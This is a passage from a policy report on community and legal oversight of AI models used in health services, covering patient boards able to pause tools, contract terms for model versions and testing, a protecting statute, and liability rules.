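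Several researchers have proposed such bodies. *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* suggests standing hospital councils, with reserved seats for the people most affected, that could choose the measures of success, define unacceptable risk and pause a tool. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for paid community bodies with authority over deployment thresholds. The most detailed plan, Mushkani's *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), would let community representatives pause particular functions and turn their complaints into tests that the operator repeats on every new version. The plan is a technical specification based on the records of four urban projects and has not yet been used in a real dispute.

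Boards that can stop a developer are rarer. Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on posts but only has to respond to the board's advice on policy. The board has sought to work with AI companies, but Meta has not moved forward with the idea (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked to delay a model, apparently without resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). A developer can evidently accept a body that can stop it, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance and does not represent an affected community.

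### The law and the contracts

The invented agreement would need two contracts and probably a statute. In the contract to buy the model, the developer would have to promise to:

- give 30 days' notice of a new version, except in an emergency;
- keep the previous version available for 90 days;
- let both sides test the model and publish the results;
- answer the board's requests with its real reasons.

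A British commission on AI in health care has recommended a broadly similar arrangement, in which contracts between manufacturers and health care providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Patients would not be a party to such a contract, so if the developer broke its promises, only the health service could sue, and it might prefer not to. The contract would therefore have to give the patients' organisation an express right to enforce these terms.

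The health service would sign a separate contract with the patients' organisation, agreeing to accept the board's decisions for whatever model it used. But a public body often cannot sign away powers that a legislature has given it, and a later management might cancel the contract. A statute would be safer. Its main clause could bar the service from changing an instruction about medicines unless the board has agreed or the chair's vote has settled the matter. The statute would also have to guarantee the board's funding, allow reviewers to read conversations under privacy law, and stop a minister from replacing the board's decision or abolishing the board, as Uganda's president and Amsterdam's city council were able to do with theirs.

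The statute should also say who pays when a patient follows a dangerous answer. If the health service always had to pay, even when the chair had outvoted it, it would have good reason to resist every relaxation. One solution is for the service to compensate the patient in every case but face no penalty if it followed a valid board decision. It could recover the money from the developer if the model had ignored its instructions.

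The state's limits could come from ordinary medical regulation. The same British commission recommended in September 2026 that new AI models, like learner drivers, start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation through their record in use (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). It also wants continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines regulator. The government has not yet formally responded. A regulator could make a joint board a condition of supervised use, though the commission's published summary does not propose this.

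All of this has to happen early. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that affected people should help decide whether a public body needs a system at all, and on what conditions, before it starts buying one. Also, once the health service has signed a five-year contract without the right to keep old versions or publish test results, the board would have to ask the developer for these rights as favours. A small health service might not get them even at the start, because a developer with millions of users can do without its business. Several services could improve their chances by writing the terms together and refusing to buy from any developer that rejects them.
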